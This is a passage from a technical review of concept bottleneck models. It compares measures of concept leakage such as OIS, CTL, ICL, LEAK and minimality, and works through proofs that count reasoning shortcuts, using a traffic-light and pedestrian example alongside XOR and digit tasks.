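OIS is computed from one learned concept at a time, so it can miss information spread over several. Suppose one score is a random bit, and another equals that bit when a pedestrian is present and its opposite otherwise. Each looks random by itself, but together they show whether a pedestrian is present. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the niche impurity score (NIS) for such cases. It measures how well a group of learned concepts predicts a true concept whose own score is not in the group. Parisini and colleagues found that NIS was very high even for hard CBMs and tended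 to fall as leakage rose.

### Excess information about the label

For concepts-task leakage, Parisini and colleagues compare how much a learned score and its true concept reveal about the label $y$. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

and the model's CTL is the average over its concepts. Dividing by the entropy of the label again keeps the score between 0 and 1.

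The merged extractor reports a red light for either hazard and never reports a pedestrian. In the 100 annotated frames (20 with only a red light, 10 with only a pedestrian, 5 with both, 65 with neither), knowing whether the light is red removes 55% of the uncertainty about whether the car must stop. The extractor's red-light output removes all of it, so its CTL is 0.45. The pedestrian output never changes and so gives no information, which makes its difference negative, and this counts as 0. The average over the two concepts is 0.23.

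ICL does not detect the problem in this extractor because it compares learned concepts with each other, and the merged output shares no information with an output that never changes. (Strictly, the score is undefined because the constant output has zero entropy.) CTL gives the swapped extractor 0.13, even though that extractor only exchanges two names and adds no information. Red lights are more common than pedestrians in these frames and reveal more about stopping, so the output named "pedestrian", which tracks red lights, appears to carry too much information.

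Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another only if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other lower, they draw no conclusion.

#### Tests against interventions

The scores were validated against an independent sign of leakage. Each model's head was given the true concepts, and its accuracy was compared with that of a head trained on true concepts. A head that depends on leaked information should do badly in this test. In the clearest case, two models of rendered 3D shapes both had 100% concept and task accuracy, but when given the true concepts, one lost no task accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in this pair and in two other pairs with nearly identical accuracies. OIS varied too much between evaluations to separate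 the models.

The next table shows how strongly each score correlated with the loss of accuracy across many CBMs. The researchers made two versions of each synthetic data set, one with weakly correlated concepts and one with strongly correlated concepts.

| Data set | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic table, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
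| 2D shapes, weakly correlated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2D shapes, strongly correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes, weakly correlated | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes, strongly correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Parisini and colleagues conclude that both of their scores outperform OIS throughout. The table supports this for CTL, but ICL does slightly worse than OIS in three of the eight rows. All three scores also predict the loss less well when the true concepts are strongly correlated, which is when a correction for correlation is most needed. However, we shouldn't expect even a perfect measure to correlate perfectly with the loss, because a head may ignore information that its inputs contain. For this reason, the researchers treat a large loss as proof of leakage but a small loss as weak evidence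 against it.

The scores also responded to likely causes of leakage. Removing some concepts the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving a linear head a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and values above about 10 tended to make the model worse at the task or leakier again.

#### Whether hard concepts are free of leakage

CTL and ICL were close to zero for hard CBMs, while OIS was well above zero and about as high as for leaky models. Parisini and colleagues consider this a weakness of OIS because they take hard, independently trained CBMs to be free of leakage by definition.

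Mahinpei and colleagues found otherwise, and the copying extractor shows how this could happen. It outputs only yes-or-no values, and training on concept annotations alone could produce it, because guessing from the traffic light improves concept accuracy if pedestrians are often hard to see. An evaluator would be right to find interconcept leakage in this extractor. Independent training prevents the label from influencing the extractor, and rounding limits each score to one bit, but neither stops an extractor from using one concept to guess another. The non-zero OIS values could reflect such guessing, the penalty for ordinary errors, or noise from the trained networks.

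### Information beyond all the concepts together

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the scores add about the label when *all* the true concepts are already known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

This gives a different result for the merged extractor. The true concepts determine exactly when the car must stop, so the scores can't add anything, and the leakage is zero for this or any other extractor in this task. But if the car had to stop for fallen trees, a red-light score whose decimals encode a fallen tree would have positive leakage.

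The measure therefore detects only information that is missing from the concept list, in line with the condition from the early papers. CTL also covers information that belongs to another concept on the list. The difference matters for the model of 3D shapes that lost 67 points. Its concept list was complete, since a head trained on the true concepts got every label right, so its leakage under the definition of Makonnen and colleagues would be practically zero.

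Conditioning on the true concepts has an advantage over CTL, which subtracts one amount of information from another. A score that detects red lights poorly but encodes fallen trees may be no more informative about the label than the true concept, and its CTL is then zero. The conditional measure still counts the score's information about the trees.

#### Dependence on the estimator

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real model, so Makonnen and colleagues estimate theirs by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and one from the true concepts and the scores. The estimated leakage is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses. Log loss depends on a classifier's predicted probabilities, so before comparing the losses they adjust both classifiers to be neither overconfident nor underconfident.

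They tested the method on artificial data where they controlled the leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. The first $b$ features determined the true concepts, and the rest leaked into the concept scores and influenced the label. Raising $b$ left fewer features to leak, so a good estimate of leakage should fall steadily as $b$ rises. They tried 30 values of $b$ with three types of classifier and 500 to 10,000 examples, and varied the amount of noise and the number of concepts.

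The estimates fell in nearly all settings, but how clearly depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, was the most reliable. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forest estimates sometimes barely changed with $b$ and were often negative, although true leakage cannot be. An estimate is negative when the classifier with more inputs predicts the label worse than the one with fewer, for instance because it overfitted.

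These scores were artificial, not learned by a model. In a preliminary test on trained CBMs, estimated leakage fell as λ rose, as Makonnen and colleagues had expected. They did not test the measure on real data.

Parisini and colleagues compute CTL and ICL by estimating mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, without training classifiers. This gave them much more stable results than OIS. But the bias of this kind of estimate depends on the number of dimensions. CTL subtracts an estimate for the true concept from an estimate for the learned score, so it becomes unreliable when the learned concept is a vector and the true one is a single number.

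### The LEAK score

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* extends the early test with irrelevant concepts to the whole concept list. The evaluator sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, the evaluator trains two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one with predicted and one with true values, and subtracts the second classifier's F1 for labels from the first's:

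$$\mathrm{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{pred}}(Y;\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(Y;\ell)$$

$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(Y;\ell)$$

The normaliser $Z$ is the largest possible average gap, so LEAK is 1 if the predicted concepts give perfect labels at every step. It is 0 if they never do better than the true concepts.

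In the 100 frames, the pedestrian concept comes first because it has the weaker correlation with stopping. With only the true pedestrian concept, a classifier can detect 15 of the 35 stops without false alarms, for an F1 of 0.6. With both true concepts, its F1 is 1, which makes $Z$ equal to 0.2. LEAK is 0 because the merged extractor's pedestrian output is constant and useless in the first step, and its predicted concepts do exactly as well as the true ones in the second.

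Suppose instead that the extractor outputs "pedestrian" for either hazard and never reports a red light. The first predicted concept is now enough to get every label right, so the gaps are 0.4 and 0, and LEAK is 1, its maximum. The two extractors merge the same concepts and differ only in the name of the merged output. LEAK can detect label information in concepts that should be nearly irrelevant, but it may miss the same information in a concept that the evaluator adds late.

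The paper also notes that a linear classifier may be unable to use information that a score encodes non-linearly, so LEAK can be zero for entangled concepts. Using a linear classifier is reasonable if the model's own head is linear, because that head can't use the information either. The paper applies LEAK to trained models whose true amount of leakage is unknown, so its results compare the models but do not test whether LEAK measures leakage accurately.

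### Minimality

All the measures of label leakage ignore information that doesn't help to predict the label. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* sets a stricter standard, under which a concept score should carry nothing about the image except its concept. A score $Z_j$ is sufficient if it retains all the information about its concept $C_j$, and minimal if it retains nothing else. For an image $X$, minimality means that

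$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$$

Once we know whether the light is red, the image should not help us predict the red-light score. Ordinary CBM training only requires sufficiency, so a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss, as long as the concept could be recovered from it.

Minimality does not penalise faithful models for correlated concepts. If the light is red, a faithful red-light output is 1 whether or not a pedestrian is present, so the image adds no further information about the output, and no separate baseline is needed. The copying extractor's pedestrian output violates minimality by 0.47 bits, but so does each output of the extractor with random errors, because an output that is wrong in glare carries information about glare. A measure of minimality therefore can't distinguish a score that contains another concept from one that contains ordinary errors.

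The paper uses minimality as a training objective instead of reporting it as a score. It adds a small model that predicts the concept score from the true concept, and penalises the difference between that prediction and the actual score. For a yes-or-no concept, the prediction is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The penalty pulls the scores for all red lights, for example, towards the same value, whatever else the images show.

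To check what the scores still contained, the researchers left some known image properties out of the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict an omitted property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores. The uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) is the share of uncertainty about the property that adding the scores removes. On one set of rendered shapes, an ordinary CBM had a URR of 21% for the orientation of the scene, which was not a concept. CTL would not include this information, because orientation was irrelevant to the label.

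URR needs annotations for properties outside the concept list, which are rarely available, so the researchers tested whether OIS and DCI could replace it. Across the models on each of five data sets, the rank correlation between OIS and URR ranged from 0.66 to 0.90, and DCI was a weaker predictor on four of the five. This result is more favourable to OIS than that of Parisini and colleagues, but URR measures hidden information in the scores, whereas their test measured how much a head depends on it. The correlations with URR also come from fewer than ten models per data set, three of which are versions of the paper's own design.

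### Measuring the wrong part of the model

A leakage score is informative about the label prediction only if the label predictor uses the concept scores that the evaluator measured. The architecture with near-zero leakage scores in *Measuring What Matters*, an energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM), does not meet this condition, because its label predictor receives the same image encoding as its concept detector.

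Measuring the encoding instead leads to a different conclusion. For withheld properties that help to predict the label, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a URR of 47% for an ECBM on the rendered shapes, compared with 18% for an ordinary CBM and 46% for a black box.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) raise a similar problem. A CEM predicts two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and gives the head a mixture weighted by the concept's probability. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in the probabilities, as it does in ordinary CBMs, but made the vectors more informative about other concepts. Someone who checked only the probabilities would conclude that leakage was falling. The change in the vectors is harder to interpret because the researchers could not subtract a baseline from the vector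 scores. When concepts are correlated, a vector that becomes better at predicting its own concept will also become better at predicting the others.

CEMs can also leak even if they predict labels well when someone corrects their concepts. During training, they receive the true values of some concepts, and each value selects the matching vector. Parisini and colleagues found that in two of five data sets, the matching vectors had become more informative about the label than the others. Correcting a concept then improves the label prediction partly because the selected vector contains more information about the label.

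#### Information that is present but unused

The benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* can show whether a model uses the extra information, because its designers know the rule behind every label. One of its tasks is to classify drawings of fictional robots by their body parts. There are 7,680 robots, and a formula gives the probability of each type from features such as the head, mouth and feet. The training images contain only six of the ten foot shapes, and in one version the concept list has a separate concept for each of these six. For the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar foot shape, all six foot concepts are false, so these concepts don't show whether the feet are pointed or flat, which the formula depends on.

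A CEM's vectors did contain the missing property, whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat. A classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet could tell the two apart with 99% accuracy. But classifiers trained on familiar feet and tested on unfamiliar ones were between 30% and 90% accurate. The model's head had also learned only from familiar feet, and the CEM did not outperform a black box even with every listed concept corrected. A leakage measure that trains a new classifier on the vectors can therefore find information that the model's own head cannot use.

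The paper also tests what the head uses in the concept scores, without needing concept annotations. The researchers rounded each model's concept predictions to yes or no and fed them back as if a person had entered them. Rounding doesn't change the model's answers about the concepts, so a large loss of task accuracy suggests that the head depended on something else in the scores.

They ran the test on models whose concepts or concept labels came from automated tools, where replacing predictions with the correct values had reduced accuracy. For ordinary CBMs with labels from CLIP, the average loss was 15 percentage points. Feeding the models their own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1, led to similar losses, so the correct values were not the cause, and the paper concludes that the models relied on leakage. Part of the loss could have another cause, because rounding also removes real uncertainty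 about the concept. A head that receives 0.55 for "red light" can give it less weight than 0.99, but after rounding it receives 1 in both cases.

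## Proofs about how many wrong concept mappings fit the labels

Accuracy and leakage scores describe a model after training, whereas counts like those from countrss depend only on the rule, the training data and the restrictions on the extractor. The proofs behind these counts also show how much disentanglement could help, since far fewer wrong concept mappings fit the labels when the extractor is disentangled.

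### The definition and its two assumptions

These proofs write $G$ for the true concepts and $C$ for the learned ones, with a lower-case $g$ for one combination of true values (and no longer for the extractor). In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution $p_\theta(C \mid X)$ that meets two conditions:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, \mathcal{D}, K) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}, \mathcal{D}, K) \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \neq p^*(G \mid X)$$

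Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the correct labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$ when its head applies the rule $K$, and $p^*$ is the true distribution. The first condition requires that no other parameter setting predicts the labels better, which excludes models that are wrong only because of poor training. The second requires that the learned concepts differ from the true ones.

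The paper makes two assumptions to count shortcuts. The first is that the input determines the true concepts. The concepts and style, such as lighting or handwriting, together produce each image, and a good enough extractor could reverse this process. This assumption fails if a van hides the pedestrian. The second is that the true concepts determine the label, through a function $\beta_K$ that applies the rule. This assumption fails if the same hazards lead to "stop" in one frame and "go" in another.

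### Counting the maps that fit

Under these assumptions, the images drop out of the problem. An extractor that treats all images of the same scene alike amounts to a map $\alpha$ from combinations of true concepts to combinations of learned ones. Marconato and colleagues prove that such an extractor fits the labels as well as possible exactly when its map leads to the right label for every combination in the data. The number of these maps is

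$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} (\beta_K \circ \alpha)(g) = \beta_K(g) \Big\}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every map $\alpha$ that the extractor's architecture allows. The support, $\mathrm{supp}(G)$, contains every combination of true concepts that occurs with non-zero probability. For a combination $g$ in the support, $\beta_K(g)$ is the true label and $(\beta_K \circ \alpha)(g)$ is the label that the rule gives for the learned concepts. The symbol $\bigwedge$ means "and", so the sum counts the maps that give the true label for every combination in the support. The correct map is always one of them, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the sum.

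A small example is the rule that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. There are four possible scenes, and an unrestricted extractor can map each one to any of the four, giving $4^4 = 256$ maps. To get the labels right, it must report a clear road as clear, but it can report each of the other three scenes as any of the three that require a stop, so $3^3 = 27$ maps fit the labels. One is correct, and the other 26 include the map that swaps the hazards and the map that merges them into "red light".

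When every combination occurs in the data and the extractor is unrestricted, the count has a simple formula. If $n_y$ combinations have the label $y$, each can map to any of the $n_y$, so the count is

$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}$$

For the sum of two digits from 0 to 9, this is about $5 \times 10^{78}$. Marconato and colleagues also apply it to BDD-OIA, the set of real dashcam images with 21 concepts, and get about $10^{903}$. That figure is at best a rough guide, because Bortolotti and colleagues do not include BDD-OIA among the rsbench tasks that meet the theorem's assumptions.

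The number of wrong mappings that fit the labels hardly depends on how the head applies the rule. Marconato and colleagues show that a mapping that fits the labels is optimal whether the head uses probabilities or fuzzy logic, or the rule is only a penalty in the training loss. Changing the reasoning method may therefore change which shortcut a model learns, but the same shortcuts remain available.

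The formula does not count extractors that treat images of the same scene differently. For example, an extractor that swaps the two hazards only at night also gets every label right. Averaged over day and night, it is a mixture of the correct map and the swap. The paper proves that under its two assumptions, every optimal solution is a mixture of maps that the formula counts, at least when the head uses probabilities. The correct map is then the only optimal solution if no other map fits the labels. If two maps fit, they have infinitely many mixtures.

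Some models can't represent every mixture within a single image. Suppose the mixture is split evenly between "only a red light" and "only a pedestrian". An extractor that predicts the two concepts independently gives each a probability of 0.5, which leaves a 0.25 probability that neither is present. The head then gives "stop" a probability of only 0.75, so the mixture doesn't fit the labels in such a model.

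### How disentanglement reduces the number of maps

An unrestricted extractor can combine the true concepts in any way, so there are $(2^k)^{2^k}$ maps for $k$ yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues call a model disentangled if its concept distribution splits into one factor per concept:

$$p_\theta(C \mid G) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_\theta(C_j \mid G_j)$$

The learned "pedestrian" concept may then depend on whether a pedestrian is present, but not on the light. The output for a yes-or-no concept can only match the true value, be its opposite, always be 0, or always be 1. For $k$ such concepts, this leaves $4^k$ maps. With 21 concepts, that is about 4.4 trillion, whereas the number of unrestricted maps has more than 13 million digits.

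This definition requires learned concept $j$ to depend on true concept $j$, so it is stricter than the one that lets disentangled concepts appear in a different order. Allowing other orders multiplies the number of maps by up to $k!$. In the car example, only the correct map fits when the order is fixed, but the swapped map also fits when the order can change.

#### Three-bit XOR

XOR shows more clearly how much the result depends on the kind of disentanglement. With three bits, the label is 1 for the four combinations that have an odd number of 1s and 0 for the other four.

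| Maps that the architecture allows | Total | Fit one training example | Fit all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any map between combinations | 16,777,216 | 8,388,608 | 65,536 |
| Each learned bit depends on one true bit, in any order | 384 | 192 | 24 |
| Each learned bit depends on one true bit, in a fixed order | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| The same map for every bit, in a fixed order | 4 | 2 | 1 |

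Without restrictions, each of the eight combinations can map to any of the four with the same label, so $4^8 = 65{,}536$ maps fit.

If each learned bit depends on only one true bit, no learned bit can be constant, because the label changes whenever a single true bit changes. Each learned bit must therefore equal its true bit or the opposite. Reversing one or all three bits would change the label, so the extractor must reverse either none of them or exactly two, which gives four maps if the order of the bits is fixed. The order doesn't affect XOR, so allowing any order gives $3! \times 4 = 24$ maps.

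If one network reads all three bits, it must map each of them the same way. Reversing all three would give the wrong label, so only the correct map fits. Marconato and colleagues use a shared network in their analysis of the XOR task and conclude that disentanglement removes all shortcuts there. But their definition of disentanglement does not require a shared network, and without one, three shortcuts remain.

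Sharing also works here only because the number of bits is odd. With any even number of bits, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right, as Bortolotti and colleagues note for two bits.

#### The effect of missing data

With a single training example, half of the maps produce the right label by chance, whichever restriction we choose. The restrictions matter more as examples accumulate. Suppose each learned bit depends on one true bit in a fixed order, and the first example is 000. This leaves 32 of the 64 maps. Adding 100 shows that the label changes with the first bit, so the first output cannot be constant, and 16 maps remain. Adding 010 and 001 does the same for the other two bits, leaving 8 maps and then 4. The other four combinations don't exclude any more maps.

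An unrestricted extractor can map each combination separately, so these four examples don't constrain how it maps the other four. About a million maps still fit the labels, compared with 65,536 when the data contains all eight combinations.

Which combinations are present can matter more than how many there are. If the four training examples are 000, 011, 101 and 110, their labels are all 0. Eight maps then fit in the fixed order, and four of these ignore the input. A rare combination rules out as many maps as a common one, because the theorem depends only on which combinations occur. Correlation between the concepts therefore changes the count only if it removes some combinations altogether.

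Even a shared network does not always compensate for missing combinations. If the data contains every pair of digits, sums identify the digits immediately, because a pair of equal digits $d$ has the sum $2d$, and this requires $\alpha(d) + \alpha(d) = 2d$. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a task with handwritten digits, the even digits appear only in the sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8. If the network reads 6 as $a$, these sums require it to read 0 as $6 - a$, 4 as $10 - a$, 8 as $a + 2$ and 2 as $8 - a$. All of these are valid digits for any $a$ from 1 to 6. The odd digits also have six solutions, so 36 maps fit. (The paper gives 49, but its own equations allow only 36.)

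#### How countrss obtains its figures

No compact formula gives the number of disentangled maps that fit an arbitrary rule, so countrss needs a solver. The tool represents a map with two tables of yes-or-no variables. One table records which true concept each learned concept depends on, and the other records how their values correspond. A map counts only if it gives the right label for every training example, assigns exactly one learned value to each true value, and assigns one true concept to each learned concept.

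Its results for XOR match the second row of the table. The total of 384 is $3! \times 4^3$, which counts a constant output once for each true bit the tool could assign it to.

The figures for AND come from the same total of 384 maps. Only the 6 orderings of the bits fit the complete data. If 111 is the only example, two of the four possibilities for each bit fit, which gives $6 \times 2^3 = 48$ maps. If the only example is negative, it excludes only the one-eighth of maps that make all three outputs 1, so 336 remain.

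By these figures, XOR is more ambiguous than AND when the data is complete, which Bortolotti and colleagues attribute to the symmetries of XOR. But AND is more ambiguous when the extractor is unrestricted and can entangle the concepts. Seven combinations have the same AND label, so $7^7 = 823{,}543$ maps fit AND, compared with 65,536 for XOR.

### Concept labels, additional tasks and reconstruction

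The formula also shows that other remedies work by adding conditions that a map must satisfy. The table below applies these remedies to the driving rule, assuming that all four scenes occur in the data.

| Training signal | Maps that fit, any extractor | Maps that fit, disentangled in any order |
|---|---|---|
| Car labels only | 27 | 2 |
| Car labels and reconstruction | 6 | 2 |
| Car labels and concept labels for "pedestrian only" | 9 | 1 |
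| Car labels and red-light labels in every frame | 4 | 1 |
| Car labels and ambulance labels | 4 | 1 |

Reconstruction trains a second network to rebuild the input from the concepts and a separate description of style. To do this perfectly, the model must give different scenes different concepts, which excludes the merged extractor but not the swap. This does not guarantee disentanglement, since four of the six remaining maps are entangled, such as one that exchanges "red light only" with "both". For XOR, reconstruction reduces the 65,536 unrestricted maps to $4! \times 4! = 576$, but it excludes none of the 24 disentangled maps, because they all give different combinations different concepts.

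The proof for reconstruction also requires that the concept part of the model contain no information about style, and that the style part contain none about the concepts. Otherwise, the model could give two different scenes the same concepts and record the difference as style.

Concept labels exclude any map that gets an annotated value wrong. If someone annotates $\nu_y$ of the combinations with label $y$, the number of unrestricted maps falls to

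$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y - \nu_y}$$

For XOR, annotating one combination for each label leaves $4^3 \times 4^3 = 4{,}096$ maps. An unrestricted extractor needs all eight combinations annotated to leave only one map. Adding reconstruction reduces this to six, three for each label, because the fourth combination can then map to only one learned combination. If the learned bits are disentangled in a fixed order, annotating a single combination is enough, because it shows whether the extractor has reversed any bit. In MNIST-EvenOdd, annotating the digits 4 and 9 fixes all ten digits for a shared network. Disentanglement and concept labels therefore work better together than their separate effects suggest.

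Training on several tasks has the same effect as combining their rules into one. The ambulance stops only for pedestrians, so its labels separate a scene with only a red light from the scenes with a pedestrian. With the car labels added, the extractor can confuse only "pedestrian only" and "both", since the car and the ambulance stop in each case. Marconato and colleagues give an example with digits and a shared network, where the training data contains only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). A network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 still gets every sum right. If the labels are products instead, the network can read 2 as any digit, because 2 appears only with 0. Only the correct mapping fits both the sums and the products.

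### When the model also learns the head

If the model has to learn its own rule, an error in the concepts can cancel an error in the head. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$, where $\beta$ is the learned head. They first define which pairs are acceptable. A pair has the intended semantics if there is a reordering $P_\pi$ of the concepts and an invertible change of values $\psi_j$ for each concept, together written $\psi$, such that

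$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi\, g) \quad\text{and}\quad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\,\psi^{-1}(c)\big)$$

where $\beta^*$ is the correct head. The extractor may exchange names or values, as long as the head reverses these changes before it applies the rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is any pair that fits the labels as well as possible without having the intended semantics. Under the same two assumptions as before, the number of joint shortcuts is

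$$\sum_{(\alpha, \beta)} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} (\beta \circ \alpha)(g) = \beta^*(g) \Big\} - N_{\text{int}}$$

where $N_{\text{int}}$ is the number of pairs with the intended semantics.

#### The identifiability theorem

If this number is zero, then every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics, provided that its head meets a condition called extremality. Without that condition, a head could use an uncertain prediction as an additional concept value. For example, it might give "go" a fairly high probability when the red-light score is 0 and "stop" a fairly high probability when it is 1, but give "turn" a probability of 1 when the score is 0.5. The intermediate score could then carry information that has no concept of its own.

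Extremality prevents the head from becoming more confident when the extractor is undecided. For any two concept combinations $c$ and $c'$ that lead to different predicted labels, and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it requires

$$\max_y \omega_y\big(\lambda \mathbb{1}_c + (1-\lambda)\mathbb{1}_{c'}\big) \le \max\Big(\max_y \omega_y(\mathbb{1}_c),\; \max_y \omega_y(\mathbb{1}_{c'})\Big)$$

where $\omega_y$ is the probability that the head gives to label $y$, and $\mathbb{1}_c$ means that the extractor is certain of $c$. Bortolotti and colleagues state that most of the architectures in their experiments satisfy this condition, but that concept-based models in general need not.

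Adding two digits has no joint shortcuts if the data contains every pair of digits and the same network reads both. If the network gave two different digits the same value, say 3 and 5, the head would receive the same input for 3 + 3 as for 5 + 5 and could not output the correct sum for both. The network must therefore give all ten digits different values. The head then receives every pair of values, and the labels determine its output for each pair.

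#### Why the number of joint shortcuts is so large

A label that gives only whether the sum is odd or even carries much less information, because two equal digits always have an even sum. For digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a fixed head and about 100,000 joint shortcuts with a learned one. But these figures are correct for the four digits from 0 to 3, if one network reads both digits and can output them in either order. For five digits, the counts are 360 and about 116 million.

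With four digits and a fixed head, the network can map each digit to either of the two digits with its parity, which gives $2^4 = 16$ maps. It can also map every digit to one of the opposite parity, which gives another 16. The free order doubles the total to 64, including the correct map.

With a learned head, the network only has to avoid giving an even and an odd digit the same value. The head is a table that assigns "even" or "odd" to each of the 16 possible pairs of values. If the network uses one value for both even digits and another for both odd ones, it produces only four of the 16 pairs. The other 12 entries can contain anything, so $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ heads fit. There are 12 ways to choose the two values and two orders, which makes 98,304 of the 110,592 joint shortcuts.

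Most of the increase therefore comes from table entries that the model never uses. Heads that differ only in these entries make the same predictions unless someone corrects the concepts by hand. The gap is much smaller if we count only extractors. Excluding those that only rename the digits or swap their positions, 48 faulty extractors fit the fixed rule and 120 fit some learned head.

#### Labels for the concepts and for the head

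Concept labels for every combination determine the extractor, but not what the head does with combinations missing from the data. A head trained on odd–odd, even–even and odd–even pairs can still learn subtraction instead of addition.

Training the head on true concepts and their labels forces it to learn the right rule if the examples cover every combination of concepts, but the extractor can still learn any shortcut that would fit the labels with a fixed head. The model has the intended semantics only if both parts are right. Reading each object separately and adding a reconstruction loss also reduce the number of faulty extractors that fit the labels, but neither gives the head any information about missing combinations.

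### From possible shortcuts to trained models

The counting theorem assumes that the model fits the labels as well as possible. Real models are trained on finitely many images and make some mistakes, so other results use statistical learning theory to determine how well label accuracy can guarantee concept accuracy. The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues includes an impossibility result for bounding the risk of a reasoning shortcut. A low label error cannot guarantee a low concept error, because the swapped extractor gets concepts wrong without ever getting a label wrong.

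The survey also presents two positive results on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability, which means that with enough examples, a learner will have a small error with high probability. One result is for factorised extractors, and the other is for heads that satisfy a condition called $k$-unambiguity. As with the counts, these guarantees depend on restricting the extractor or the rule.

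None of these results gives the probability that training will end in a shortcut. For unrestricted three-bit XOR, one of the 65,536 maps that fit is correct, but a network's chance of learning it isn't necessarily one in 65,536, because the starting weights, the architecture and the optimiser all make some maps easier to reach than others. A task with thousands of shortcuts could in principle lead to the right concepts more often than a task with only one shortcut.

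Even if only one concept mapping fits the labels, a model that has not reached the optimum may make label errors and have the wrong concepts. To find out how often shortcuts occur, researchers have to train the same model many times from different starting weights and compare the concepts it learns with the true ones.

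## Proofs and arguments about correlated concepts

The counting formula depends only on whether each combination of concepts occurs in the data, not on how often. This helps clarify the common claim that correlated concepts cannot be disentangled, which people make about three different situations. In the first, some combinations are rare, as when pedestrians cross mostly at red lights but occasionally at green ones. In the second, the data lacks a combination that could exist, as when pedestrians cross only at red lights wherever the cameras were recording. In the third, a combination is impossible, such as a traffic light being red and green at once.

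### Rare, missing and impossible combinations

Suppose the rule is that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. The table counts the maps from true scenes to learned ones that fit this rule. Each count includes the correct map.

| Scenes in the data | Car labels, any extractor | Car labels, disentangled in any order | Car and concept labels, any extractor | Car and concept labels, disentangled in any order |
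|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, however rare | 27 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All except "pedestrian only" | 36 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Only "neither" and "both" | 48 | 6 | 16 | 2 |

Rare combinations belong in the first row, so this kind of correlation adds no shortcuts if the data is unlimited and the model fits it perfectly.

Correlation between concepts makes learning harder when data is finite. Suppose red lights and pedestrians each appear in half of the frames, but only one frame in 1,000 shows a pedestrian without a red light, and only one in 1,000 shows a red light without a pedestrian. An extractor that copies its red-light output into its pedestrian output is then right about pedestrians in 99.8% of frames, and the car makes the right decision in 99.9%. A training set of 1,000 frames has a 37% chance of containing no pedestrian without a red light. A set of 5,000 will contain about five such frames,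 which is very few for learning to recognize pedestrians without relying on the light.

Label frequency can affect how easily a model learns concepts, even when the concepts are uncorrelated and the task has no shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues describe work by Tsamoura and colleagues (2025) on predicting the larger of two digits. A label of 0 means that both digits are 0, but if all digits are equally common, only 1% of pairs have this label, while 19% have the label 9. Zeros will then be harder for a model to learn than nines.

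If a combination is missing, more data from the same source does not help. In the second row, concept labels leave four maps because the extractor can output anything for a pedestrian without a red light. One of the four outputs neither a pedestrian nor a red light in that case, as would happen if a network detected pedestrians only when the light was red. In the third row, the pedestrian output could track pedestrians, red lights, the presence of at least one of them, or the presence of both. The same is true of the red-light output, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 maps.

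Requiring disentanglement reduces the four maps to one, because the pedestrian output may then depend on only one true concept, and we can tell which one from the frames with only a red light. The same requirement reduces the 16 maps to two, the correct map and the one that swaps the two concepts. But we cannot tell from the data whether an extractor is disentangled, because all 16 maps make the same predictions on that data.

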